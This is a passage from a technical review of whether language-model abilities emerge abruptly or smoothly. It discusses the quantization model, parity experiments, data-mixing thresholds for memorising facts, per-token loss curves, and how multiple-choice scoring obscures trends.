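where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the fractions add up to 1. Assume also that each token relies on only one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, with the same a and b for every quantum. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its mean loss is

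L_n = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

= a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

An integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity approximates the remaining sum and equals n^−α/α. Hence

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The excess loss, meaning the part that further learning could remove, is proportional to n^−α.

With α = 0.4, 31% of the original excess loss remains after the model has learned 10 quanta, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. The next quantum removes 3.6% of the remaining excess after 10 quanta, 0.4% after 100 and 0.04% after 1,000. Each quantum causes a complete jump on the tokens that depend on it, but after the first few hundred quanta, none of these jumps would be visible in the mean loss.

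Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law by relating n to the resources used in training. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, n is the last quantum that appears often enough in D examples. n is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

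The result changes little if some quanta lower the loss more than others where they apply. In one variant, b is the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequencies, so rarer quanta lower the loss more where they apply. The excess loss then has an extra logarithmic term but still approaches a power law.

### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task whose quanta they knew in advance. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. Parity is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Another 500 bits identified the subtask, but the network had to learn which of the 161,700 possible sets of three bits each subtask used.

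With α set to 0.4, the frequency of the k-th subtask was proportional to k^−1.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the rarest was 6,000 times less frequent. Each training step used 20,000 examples, so the rarest subtask appeared about once per step. The networks had a single hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons.

The mean loss fell smoothly, following approximate power laws, as the researchers increased the number of parameters, training steps or examples. On each subtask, however, the loss plateaued and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks. Right-or-wrong scoring cannot have produced these drops, because they were measured in loss.

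This experiment proves that abrupt learning can add up to a smooth total. It is weaker evidence about whether language learning works this way, because parity is unusually all-or-nothing. A network that has identified two of the three relevant bits still can't predict the answer better than chance, whereas partial knowledge improves predictions in many language problems.

Even in this favorable setting, not all the exponents matched the theory. The time needed to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the theory's assumed −1. By that fit, the rarest subtask takes about 1,150 times as long to learn as the most common one, rather than 6,000 times. The loss therefore fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. The curves for model size were noisier, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's random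 initial weights affect which subtasks it learns.

### How abrupt the pieces are

The quantization model treats each quantum as a switch and gives no reason why learning should be sudden. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply one for the parity task. They represent the strength of each skill as the product of two parameters, one for each layer of a simple network. Each parameter grows at a rate that depends on the other, so growth is slow when both are small and speeds up as they increase. If R is the skill's strength as a fraction of its final value, R0 its starting strength and p its frequency, then after T training steps

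R = 1 / (1 + (1/R0 − 1) · exp(−c·p·T))

where c is the same for every skill. Frequency and time appear only as the product p·T, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly. On a logarithmic axis of training steps, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in position.

The formula also gives the transition width, which is the time R takes to reach 90% divided by the time it takes to reach 10%. These times are proportional to ln(1/R0 − 1) + 2.197 and ln(1/R0 − 1) − 2.197, respectively. The width is 2.8 for a skill that starts at a hundredth of its final strength, 1.9 for one that starts at a thousandth, and 1.4 for one that starts at a millionth. A skill with a weaker initial trace therefore has a longer plateau, followed by a sharper rise relative to the time already spent. Nam and colleagues adjusted one constant to fit a network trained on a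 single parity skill, and the formula then predicted when networks trained on five skills would learn each of them.

Nam and colleagues assume in their model that skills are independent. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, start from a network whose parts can interfere with one another and prove that the parts learn nearly independently. The network has to recover a sum of many components of decreasing size. Each component has a critical time, before which the network makes almost no progress on it and after which the network has recovered it almost completely. If the size of the p-th component is proportional to 1/p, its critical time is roughly proportional to p, and the total squared error falls roughly as 1/t, where t is training time.

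The window around each critical time also shrinks, relative to that time, as the number of input dimensions grows. This is close to a phase transition in the physics sense. The theorem applies to random Gaussian inputs and to components that the researchers chose because they produce long plateaus. It shows that such components can add up to a smooth total, but it doesn't show that language contains them.

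### When every item waits for the same thing

If items switch from wrong to right at scattered points, the aggregate is smooth. It stays sharp when many items switch together, for example because they share a prerequisite such as the answer format. Suppose a test accepts only a single letter, and a small model responds to every question with a paragraph. It scores zero on all items, even those it could otherwise get right. If f is the chance that a model answers with a letter and q is its average accuracy when it does, the aggregate score is roughly f·q. If q is 60%, the score goes from zero to about 60% when f goes from zero to one.

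In this case averaging does not smooth the jump, because every item's curve jumps at the same place. The jump is real, but a thousand items are only one piece of evidence for it, because they all reflect the same event. An experimenter can look for such a prerequisite by supplying it. If worked examples in the prompt teach a small model the format and its score rises at once, the format was holding the score down.

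Shared prerequisites can also be skills. Michaud and colleagues' model treats quanta as independent, which they list as a limitation because some quanta may depend on others. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested such dependence with 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together. They followed nine models, of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through training. Models mostly reached a set accuracy threshold on a chained task only after reaching it on its component tasks. The order in which tasks reached the threshold was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

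A missing prerequisite can hide progress in an average. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, chains of steps that included spelling a word backwards usually scored zero throughout training. Scores on a benchmark made of such chains would stay flat however much the models improved at the other steps, and would rise all at once if a model suddenly learned to reverse words. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about GSM8K, whose word problems may require fluency with numbers, planning over several steps and an understanding of the text. When scores on it stall, the total doesn't show which of these is missing. Their experiment looked at the order in which models learned tasks and didn't measure how sharply any task improved. They scored every task by exact match and tested only about 20 checkpoints per model.

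A simultaneous jump also does not prove that the items share a single mechanism. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a jump on a task looks the same whether the network has acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones together. In the quantization model, too, a benchmark can rise abruptly either because its items all depend on one quantum or because they depend on different quanta with similar frequencies.

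### Facts that are equally rare

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, produced the second kind of jump. They invented 320,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They wrote these facts in varied sentences and mixed the sentences with educational web text. They counted a fact as memorised if the model exactly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". The facts are unrelated, but each person appears equally often.

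With the proportion of biographies fixed, models from 14 million parameters upwards scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then accuracy rose rapidly to above 60%. A higher proportion of biographies lowered the size at which this happened. There was also a threshold in the proportion itself. For models with 70 million parameters, average accuracy over three training runs was:

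| Share of biographies in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The rise starts suddenly, but the climb from 7% to 58% spans a 1.5-fold increase in the share of biographies. Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still scored close to zero after reading each biography about 3,000 times. The transition also appears in the loss, so exact-match scoring is not the cause.

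Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and must choose what to spend it on. Suppose it can store M bits of information about its training data. Let r be the share of biographies in the data and p the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more bit of biography lowers the total loss by r·p, whatever the size of the model. If the loss on web text follows a power law A·M^−γ, another bit spent there lowers the total loss by (1 − r)·A·γ·M^−(γ+1), which shrinks as the model grows. A small model therefore does best to spend all its capacity on web text. The two uses become equally valuable at

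M* = (A·γ·(1 − r) / (r·p))^(1/(γ+1))

Above M*, all additional capacity should go to biographies until the model has stored them all. Every fact has the same frequency, so they all become worth learning at the same point.

Strictly, this predicts a ramp rather than a step. Memorisation starts at M* and finishes at M* + H, where H is the total number of bits of information in the biographies. The smaller H is relative to M*, the sharper the rise. When biographies are the only training data, nothing competes with them for capacity, so the theory predicts steady growth with no threshold. This agrees with earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Gu and colleagues took as their starting point.

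A further experiment supports this explanation. A 410-million-parameter model memorised almost none of a larger set of 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues discarded some of the people but kept the overall share of biographies the same, so each remaining person appeared more often. Keeping 25% of the people raised accuracy to 23.5%, which is close to the maximum possible if the model knows nothing about the people it never saw. Keeping 56.25% gave 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% gave almost zero. The frequency of each fact explains this drop more easily than a shortage of total capacity does, because the model could memorise hundreds of thousands of people but learned almost none when it saw slightly more.

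The theory also predicts when the aggregate should be smooth. The lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact is proportional to M^−(γ+1). Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies and measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with their prediction of 1.28. At the measured exponent, if two facts differ in frequency by a factor of 1,000, the model sizes needed to learn them differ by a factor of about 400. A test that covers all the facts will therefore improve gradually as models grow, even if each fact still has a sharp threshold.

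Web text is a mixture of this kind, and Gu and colleagues expect less obvious transitions when the added data contains facts of varying difficulty. They also looked for the single-fact threshold in existing models, using visits to a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the subject appears in training data. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a subject needed for a model to know about it generally fell as model size increased, roughly following a power law. This is consistent with the theory, but page visits are an indirect measure, and the slope differed between families.

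They also found thresholds on questions about the slope of a line between two points with random coordinates from 0 to 99. Accuracy on these questions probably rises together because they share a prerequisite, the procedure for calculating a slope, whereas the biographies share only their rarity.

### Why the aggregate cannot settle the matter

A smooth total may hide jumps in individual items, or the items may be smooth too. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives both possibilities from one model of data. He places all possible inputs on a grid and links neighbours that the same function can handle. With few links, the data forms separate clusters. Near a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a quantum. Above the critical density, one cluster dominates. A larger network then fits the same function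 with finer patches, and its error falls as N^−(c/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the cluster and c depends on the type of network.

Both cases can produce the same power law. Quanta with α = 0.4 give an excess loss proportional to N^−0.4, and so does a network with c = 4 that gradually fits a single ten-dimensional cluster. Michaud and colleagues concede that gradual improvement seems typical of language models and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

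Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. A model that scores 30% may have a 30% chance of solving each item, or it may always solve 30% of the items and never solve the rest. Sampling several answers to each item distinguishes these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, in the first case, but it stays at 30% in the second because more attempts don't help on items the model never solves.

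Now suppose a larger model scores 60%. In the first case, its chance of success has doubled on every item. In the second, 30% of the items have gone from never being solved to always being solved. At each model size, the aggregate score is the same in both cases.

Two attempts per item are enough to distinguish a model with a 30% chance of success on every item from one that always solves 30% of the items and never solves the rest. If p is the chance of success on an item, the chance that both attempts succeed is p². Averaged over the items, this is 9% for the first model and 30% for the second. The attempts must be random samples from the model's probabilities. If the model always gives its most probable answer, every item scores 0 or 1, and any model that scores 30% will look like the second.

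The share of items with intermediate success rates also gives a rough estimate of transition width from a single model. If switching points are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute and each item's transition spans a tenfold range, about a third of the items will have success rates between 10% and 90% at any given scale. If each transition spans only a factor of 1.26, about 3% will. But an item can stay at 50% permanently, for example because its wording allows two answers, so an intermediate success rate doesn't prove that the item is partway through a transition. Proving that requires measuring the same item's success rate at several scales.

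## Does the loss on single tokens fall in steps?

A single next-token prediction is the smallest item anyone can score, and a few pages of text contain thousands of them. Its loss is continuous, so a jump can't come from the marking rule. Two studies seem to disagree about how this loss falls. Michaud and colleagues found in 2023 that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, while Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that a token's loss falls mainly in one localised drop.

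### Pythia tokens across seven model sizes

Michaud and colleagues tested whether their quantization model, in which networks learn indivisible quanta of knowledge or skill, describes real language models. They used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. They compared seven sizes, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the embedding parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back. For each size, they recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Among the six smaller models, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the mean loss by about 17%. The largest model did not fit the trend.

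Histograms of token losses for the Pythia models don't have the two peaks that the simplest version of the quantization model predicts. In that version, every token has one of two losses, and scaling up moves tokens from one peak to the other. In the Pythia histograms, losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them. But most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

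This counts against the simplest version of the quantization model, but not against steps in general. Even a perfect model would have different losses on different tokens, because only one word is likely after "once upon a", while hundreds are likely after "she bought a". If losses start and finish at different levels on different tokens, they will fill the whole range of the histogram even when each one falls in a single step.

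Following the same token across models is more informative. On some tokens, the loss stayed roughly level and then dropped at one model size. On most, it fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call the first kind monogenic, meaning that the prediction depends on one quantum, and the second kind polygenic, meaning that it depends on several quanta learned at different scales. Tokens range between these extremes, and the published curves are examples chosen from near the ends.

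Labelling a token polygenic already assumes the quantization model. A gradual curve can't refute that model, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve and a defender can always call the token highly polygenic. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* analyses a solvable model in which each feature has a sharp recovery threshold and the transitions add up to a power law. In its numerical experiments, the thresholds blur at finite size, so a real network might also show a gradual curve where the theory predicts a step.

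Conversely, noise can make a gradual curve look like a step. Each Pythia size in this comparison comes from one training run, and Michaud and colleagues warn that apparent steps could reflect chance differences between runs. If noise produced a false step for one in every 10,000 tokens, the sample of 10 million tokens would contain about 1,000 of them.

They suggest training several seeds at each size and checking whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly. A smooth mean would not rule out jumps, because averaging can hide them, so the losses of the individual runs at each size would be more informative. Even a real drop between two neighbouring models could be spread over a fairly wide range of sizes, because neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of 2.6 on average.

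They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted almost perfectly and grouped those on which training would adjust the parameters in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24. The scaling law implies −1.08, but the measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2. On the parity problems, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Groups found in one finished model can't show whether it acquired the skills abruptly.

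### The same tokens in five training runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, used repeated runs, which the Pythia comparison lacks, but followed tokens through training rather than across model sizes. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, changing the initial weights and the order of the training text each time. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded the loss on one million tokens, each in its own context. The loss on single tokens often fell or rose suddenly while the average fell smoothly, and many of these changes recurred in all five runs.

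To measure the agreement, Chang and colleagues compared a token's curve from one run with every curve from another run. Typically, the same token's curve was closer than 99.93% of the others. This figure partly reflects the level of the curves rather than their shape, because a curve that ends at 1 bit is far from one that ends at 12 bits, whatever their shapes. Learning times are a better test of timing, and they correlated at 0.84 between runs.

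Learning time here means the point at which the loss has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits, so for a token whose loss bottoms out at 2 bits, halfway is 8.8 bits. If that token makes up one in 400 tokens, a model that ignores context and always gives it a probability of 1/400 already has a slightly lower loss than that. Learning time can therefore reflect when a model learned how common a word is, rather than when it learned to predict the word from its context. Word frequency alone accounts for 76% of the variation in learning times.

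Word frequency can't so easily explain the sudden changes later in training. The mix of training text stays the same throughout, and its order differs between runs, so a change that recurs at about the same step can't be due to the examples in that step. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model must first have reached a certain state, and that some things can be learned only after others. The recurrence across runs makes noise an unlikely explanation for many sudden changes along training steps, but it doesn't show how many steps each change takes.

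The loss on a single token can also rise during training. Among 269 tokens that ended with very low loss but had large rises along the way, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. Such a rise need not mean that the model got worse overall, because a better set of predictions can still give less probability to the word that came next. Because losses can both rise and fall, Chang and colleagues fitted a flexible curve made of 25 straight segments instead of a sigmoid, or logistic curve, which can only rise or only fall.

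### One sigmoid for every token

Wang and colleagues made the other choice. Let a stand for a position on the axis, which can be training steps, amount of data or model scale. They fit the loss on token i with

loss_i(a) ≈ post_i + Δ_i · [1 − σ(λ_i · (a − τ_i))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and post_i is the level at which the loss settles. The other three parameters describe the drop: Δ is its size, λ its sharpness and τ its centre, which is the token's learning time. They don't claim that real tokens follow this formula exactly. They use it to pick out the main change in a noisy curve, and they let Δ be negative so that it can also describe forgetting.

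They trained more than 110 models on a mixture of Chinese and English prose, mathematics and code. Most were mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

| Axis | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One 1.5-billion-parameter model | Checkpoints over 300 billion tokens |
| Data | 290 million parameters | 50 runs on 1 to 35 billion tokens |
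| Model scale | 10 billion training tokens | 60 variants, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

The slope of a sigmoid is a bump. For token i, the loss falls fastest at τ_i, at a rate of Δ_i·λ_i/4, and the area under the bump is Δ_i. Wang and colleagues shifted all the bumps to a common centre and averaged them to get a single shape, g. They also recorded the distribution of learning times, p(τ). If every token has roughly the shape g, the total loss should fall at the rate

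−L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ

Adding up copies of the average bump, one at each token's learning time, gave a close match to the measured rate on all three axes. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later. This long tail of learning times followed roughly the same power law as the rate at which the total loss fell.

They also compared the average bumps across seven categories of text, including mathematics, code and general web pages. The shapes were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 (1 would be a perfect match), but the timing varied much more. Models learned books, papers and general web text first, and reasoning and code last. Tokens that needed a long stretch of context came later than those predictable from the last few words.

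### How narrow are the drops?

A sigmoid can be steep or gradual, so a good sigmoid fit does not establish that the loss on a token falls in a step. Whether it does depends on the fitted value of λ.

Wang and colleagues give a median λ of 0.313 for the step axis but no unit. A sigmoid takes 4.39/λ units to get from 10% to 90% of its drop, so the median token takes 14 units. The axis appears to be linear, because their formulas don't take its logarithm and 14 units on a base-10 logarithmic axis would be a factor of 10^14. The median drop takes about 5% of the run if the unit is a billion tokens, but almost half if the whole run is only 30 units long. They mark the 10% to 90% interval on 50 example tokens, but they chose those as "high-signal" cases and don't report how widths are distributed over the full set.

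The raw axis also matters because tokens with equal λ have equal widths in steps on it, but the proportional increase in training over that width can differ. A token centred at 20 units goes from 10% to 90% between 13 and 27, roughly a doubling of training. A token with the same λ centred at 200 does so between 193 and 207, an increase of only 7%. The second token therefore has a far smaller transition width, even though the two bumps have the same shape.

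A raw axis can also make a gradual curve look like a drop. Suppose a token's loss is proportional to a^−0.5 as a goes from 1 to 100, which is a power law with no abrupt change. 90% of the improvement has happened by a = 28, so on a raw axis the curve falls steeply near the left edge and then flattens out. The transition width, measured as the factor by which a increases, is about 23.

A sigmoid fit can also merge several drops into one. If a token's loss falls by 1 at step 100 and by another 1 at step 200 in a 300-step run, the best-fitting sigmoid is a single wide curve centred at step 150, where the loss didn't change. Michaud and colleagues would call this token polygenic, while Wang and colleagues would record one learning time. So a sigmoid can make abrupt changes look gradual as well as make gradual changes look abrupt, and a fit that assumes one drop can't show how many there were.

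The drops are also small, with a median Δ of 0.815. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of that size makes the correct token 2.3 times as probable, for example by raising its probability from 10% to 23%. A typical "learning event" is therefore only a modest improvement, whereas in the parity problems the loss on a subtask fell to nearly zero once the network had learned it.

### What the reconstruction can show

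The close match between the reconstructed and measured total loss is weak evidence that the method fits single tokens well, because errors in the individual fits tend to cancel when averaged over a large validation set. Wang and colleagues also tested small dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with a different training text and tokenizer. The reconstruction still explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate at which the total loss fell. This is good evidence that the method isn't tied to one architecture, but these percentages measure only the fit to the total loss, and they report no corresponding figure for individual tokens.

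In fact, a power law in the total is compatible with drops of any width. Suppose the number of tokens learned around time τ is proportional to τ^−s, and every drop has the same width as a factor, so that a token's loss falls at the rate (1/τ)·h(a/τ) for some shape h. Adding up the tokens and substituting u = a/τ gives

∫ τ^−s · (1/τ) · h(a/τ) dτ = a^−s · ∫ u^(s−1) · h(u) du

The last integral is a constant. Making the drops narrower or wider changes h, and so the constant's value, but the total still follows a^−s. The exponent comes entirely from the spread of learning times, which supports Wang and colleagues' central claim about scaling laws.

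The power law could also come from something other than a spread of learning times. Wang and colleagues considered whether it comes from the general dynamics of training, or whether the loss on each token follows its own power law. They argue against the first explanation because a token's loss curve looked much the same in three separate runs. This rules out random noise, but systematic dynamics would also repeat from run to run.

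*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) proposes dynamics of that kind, tracing the power law to two standard parts of a language model: the softmax function, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss. When the correct predictions are peaked, meaning that a few tokens take most of the probability, these two parts alone make the loss fall with training time to the power −1/3. Pythia models' predictions are peaked enough for this to apply, and their losses follow this rule. The mechanism does not require different tokens to be learned at different times.

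Wang and colleagues argue against the second alternative because the token curves they observed don't look like power laws. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* also recorded the loss on single tokens, training the open model OLMo-2 with several amounts of data, but found that power laws fitted a substantial fraction of the curves well. The curves were noisy and varied greatly, with no obvious shared form.

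One study fitted sigmoids and the other fitted power laws, but both may fit a noisy curve well. A fair comparison would fit both to the same tokens and test their predictions at held-out checkpoints, which would also keep the sigmoid from benefiting from its extra parameter. It should also include a curve with two drops. Wang and colleagues have released the losses of one million tokens from their main run, so anyone can run this test without training a model.

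### Training on what the model is about to learn

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to adjust the training mixture. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate training text. They scored each passage by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring passages and fewer low-scoring ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

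This intervention shows that the learning times help predict which text will benefit a model at a given stage, which curve fitting alone can't show. But the window from 2,000 to 3,800 spans almost a doubling of training. A passage whose tokens improved gradually, and fastest during that window, would score just as well as one whose tokens all jumped. The speed-up therefore supports the estimates of when tokens improve, but it isn't evidence of how suddenly they improve.

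The effect was much larger on artificial data. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of varying length, scoring only the final answer. They resumed training at three points, each time moving ten percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had already learned to those it was about to learn. The model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. Examples that the model would normally learn much earlier or much later gave little benefit. Choosing whole passages of real text may have helped so much less because each passage contains many tokens with different learning times, while each arithmetic example has only one scored token.

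The extra practice made the drops come earlier but did not consistently make them steeper. In the formula by Nam and colleagues for independent parity skills, practising a skill twice as often also halves the number of steps the drop takes. The arithmetic model doesn't seem to follow that rule, probably because its skills depend on one another. Solving a long expression requires the same operations as solving a short one.

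### From training steps to model size

Emergent abilities are usually described as appearing with greater model size, but the best evidence that a token's loss drops within a short interval comes from training steps. A larger model is a different network, not a later checkpoint of the same one, so whether the token's loss curve has the same shape over model size as over training depends on why larger models do better.

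Larger models may simply learn faster. Suppose the time a model needs to learn a token is proportional to M^−β, where M is the model's size. If all models train on the same amount of text, a larger one is further along the same loss curve, so a drop seen over training steps also appears across model sizes, but with a different width. A drop that spans a factor of w in steps spans a factor of w^(1/β) in size. For w = 2, that is a factor of 4 if β = 0.5 and 16 if β = 0.25. A fairly narrow drop during training could therefore be a gradual decline across model sizes.

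This effect may explain much of the result of the model-scale experiment by Wang and colleagues. Every variant trained on 10 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter for the largest. The model used to study training steps saw 200 tokens per parameter. With more training, the smaller variants might also have learned many of the tokens that the larger variants predicted better.

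Smaller models may never learn some other tokens, however long they train. Chang and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues in which larger models learned some examples, usually late in training, on which smaller models stalled or even got worse. A small model's loss on such a token doesn't drop during training, so its training curve can't be used to infer a drop as model size increases.

The fits along model size also rest on weaker data. Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings for each size and built the curve from the best results. Neighbouring points therefore come from separate runs, which may differ in settings and random choices as well as in size. Their repeated runs were for the fits along training steps. As Michaud and colleagues warned about Pythia, a step in the loss on a single token might therefore be a difference between two runs. This warning applies less to the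 distribution of learning times, because random shifts in single tokens largely average out.

The range of sizes also matters. The variants span a 12-fold range of computation per token, from 0.42 to 5 billion operations, while the Pythia models span a 337-fold range of parameters. If the loss on a token fell in separate steps about a factor of ten apart in model size, the Pythia comparison would include two or three of them, and the narrower experiment would usually include one. Michaud and colleagues would then describe a token that improves at several scales, Wang and colleagues would describe one with a single localised drop, and both would be right about the range they measured.

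## Do whole benchmark questions change as sharply as single tokens?

The loss on a token depends on a single probability, but the score on a benchmark question usually depends on many, because the answer usually takes several tokens and producing them may require different skills. On a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. The score on a question can therefore change more gradually or more abruptly than the loss on the tokens in its answer.

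Suppose a question has only one acceptable answer, 12 tokens long, and the loss on each token drops once, by 0.8, which is about the median drop that Wang and colleagues measured. If the drops come at different points in training, the log-probability of the whole answer rises in 12 small steps and looks almost gradual. But each drop multiplies the chance of generating the answer by 2.2. That chance is 9% of its final value with three drops left, 20% with two and 45% with one, so nearly all of the visible rise comes from the last three drops. Success on the question jumps if those drops come close together and climbs in stages if they are far apart, however sharp each token's drop is.

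### From a probability to a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, scored every question separately on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested models from five families. The largest set came from Pythia, with eight model sizes and eight checkpoints of each. For each question, they followed the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

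log-probability of the correct answer → its probability → its share among the listed options → right or wrong

The first two scores treat the correct answer as one of all the texts the model could produce. The third divides its probability by the total for the listed options:

share = p(correct) / (sum of p over all listed options)

The mark is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

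At each step, the researchers calculated the correlation between a question's score and training compute. They mainly used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. It equals 1 if every model trained with more compute scores higher than every model trained with less. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 for log-probability in every model family they looked at. Turning log-probability into probability keeps the models in the same order, so this percentage stayed the same. Dividing each probability by the total for the listed options cut the percentage to about 40%, and converting the resulting shares into marks lowered it further.

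The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Replacing the mark with the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used in 2023 to smooth out jumps, did not restore the link with compute. The Brier score gives partial credit, but it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

### What the wrong options do

In the following invented example, four models of increasing size answer a question with four options.

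| Model | p(correct) | Log-probability | Most probable wrong option | Other two wrong options | Share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.004 | 0.0005 each | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.003 | −5.8 | 0.002 | 0.001 each | 0.43 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.010 | −4.6 | 0.020 | 0.005 each | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.030 | −3.5 | 0.020 | 0.005 each | 0.50 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer roughly triples from each model to the next, so its rank correlation with model size is 1. The correlation is 0.8 for the share and 0.45 for the mark. Someone who tested only models 1 and 2 would report that the ability had appeared, and someone who tested only models 2 and 3 would report that it had vanished, even though the probability of the correct answer roughly tripled in both cases.

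Even the correct answer's share of the probability doesn't always determine whether the model is marked right. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets all of it. With four options, the model is always right when the correct answer's share is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

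They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But among questions where the correct answer was equally probable, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't simply cancel out in a benchmark's average, because a small shift in probability between two wrong options can change the mark on one question but not another.

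A simple model shows what this does to the transition width. Suppose a question has one serious wrong option, and that over some range of training compute C the probability of the right answer grows as C^a and that of the wrong one as C^b. The right answer's share of the two is then

share = 1 / (1 + (C/C0)^−(a−b))

where C0 is the compute at which the two options tie. The share goes from 10% to 90% as compute increases by a factor of 81^(1/(a−b)). With a = 1, that is a factor of 81 if the wrong option's probability stays fixed, but 6,561 if b = 0.5. When the wrong option also gains probability, the share changes much more slowly than the correct answer's own probability would suggest.

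In this model the mark still changes only once, at C0, because both probabilities follow smooth curves, but real probabilities fluctuate between checkpoints. With b = 0.5, the gap between the two log-probabilities changes by only 1.15 for every tenfold increase in compute. If fluctuations can move the gap by 0.5 in either direction, the answer could be marked right or wrong anywhere within a sevenfold range of compute. The mark on a multiple-choice question can therefore switch back and forth several times while the right answer slowly becomes more probable than the wrong one.

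### What a rank correlation misses

A rank correlation measures whether a score keeps moving in one direction and ignores how far it moves at each step, so the 90% figure isn't evidence that most questions improve gradually. If six models, in order of increasing compute, assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the rank correlation with compute is exactly 1, even though almost all of the change happens between the third model and the fourth.

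Even a right-or-wrong mark that jumps once and never changes again can have a high correlation. If a fraction q of the models come before the jump, then for a large set of models

rank correlation = √(3q(1 − q))

A clean jump halfway along the range scores 0.87. One a quarter or three quarters of the way along scores 0.75, and one after the first tenth of the models scores 0.52. So even a clean jump passes the 0.75 cut-off only if it falls in the middle half of the range.

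Low correlations are just as hard to interpret. A question whose share fluctuates throughout training can have the same correlation as one whose share stays roughly level, with some noise, and then jumps near the end. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Pearson correlation, which does respond to the shape of a curve. But if the models are evenly spaced along the compute axis, a clean jump halfway still gives a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

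Their result is strong evidence that the probability of the correct answer rises fairly steadily with compute on most questions, and that comparing it with the probabilities of the wrong options makes this trend less steady. It does not show whether the rise on any one question takes a twofold or a thousandfold increase in compute.

### Success rates on written answers

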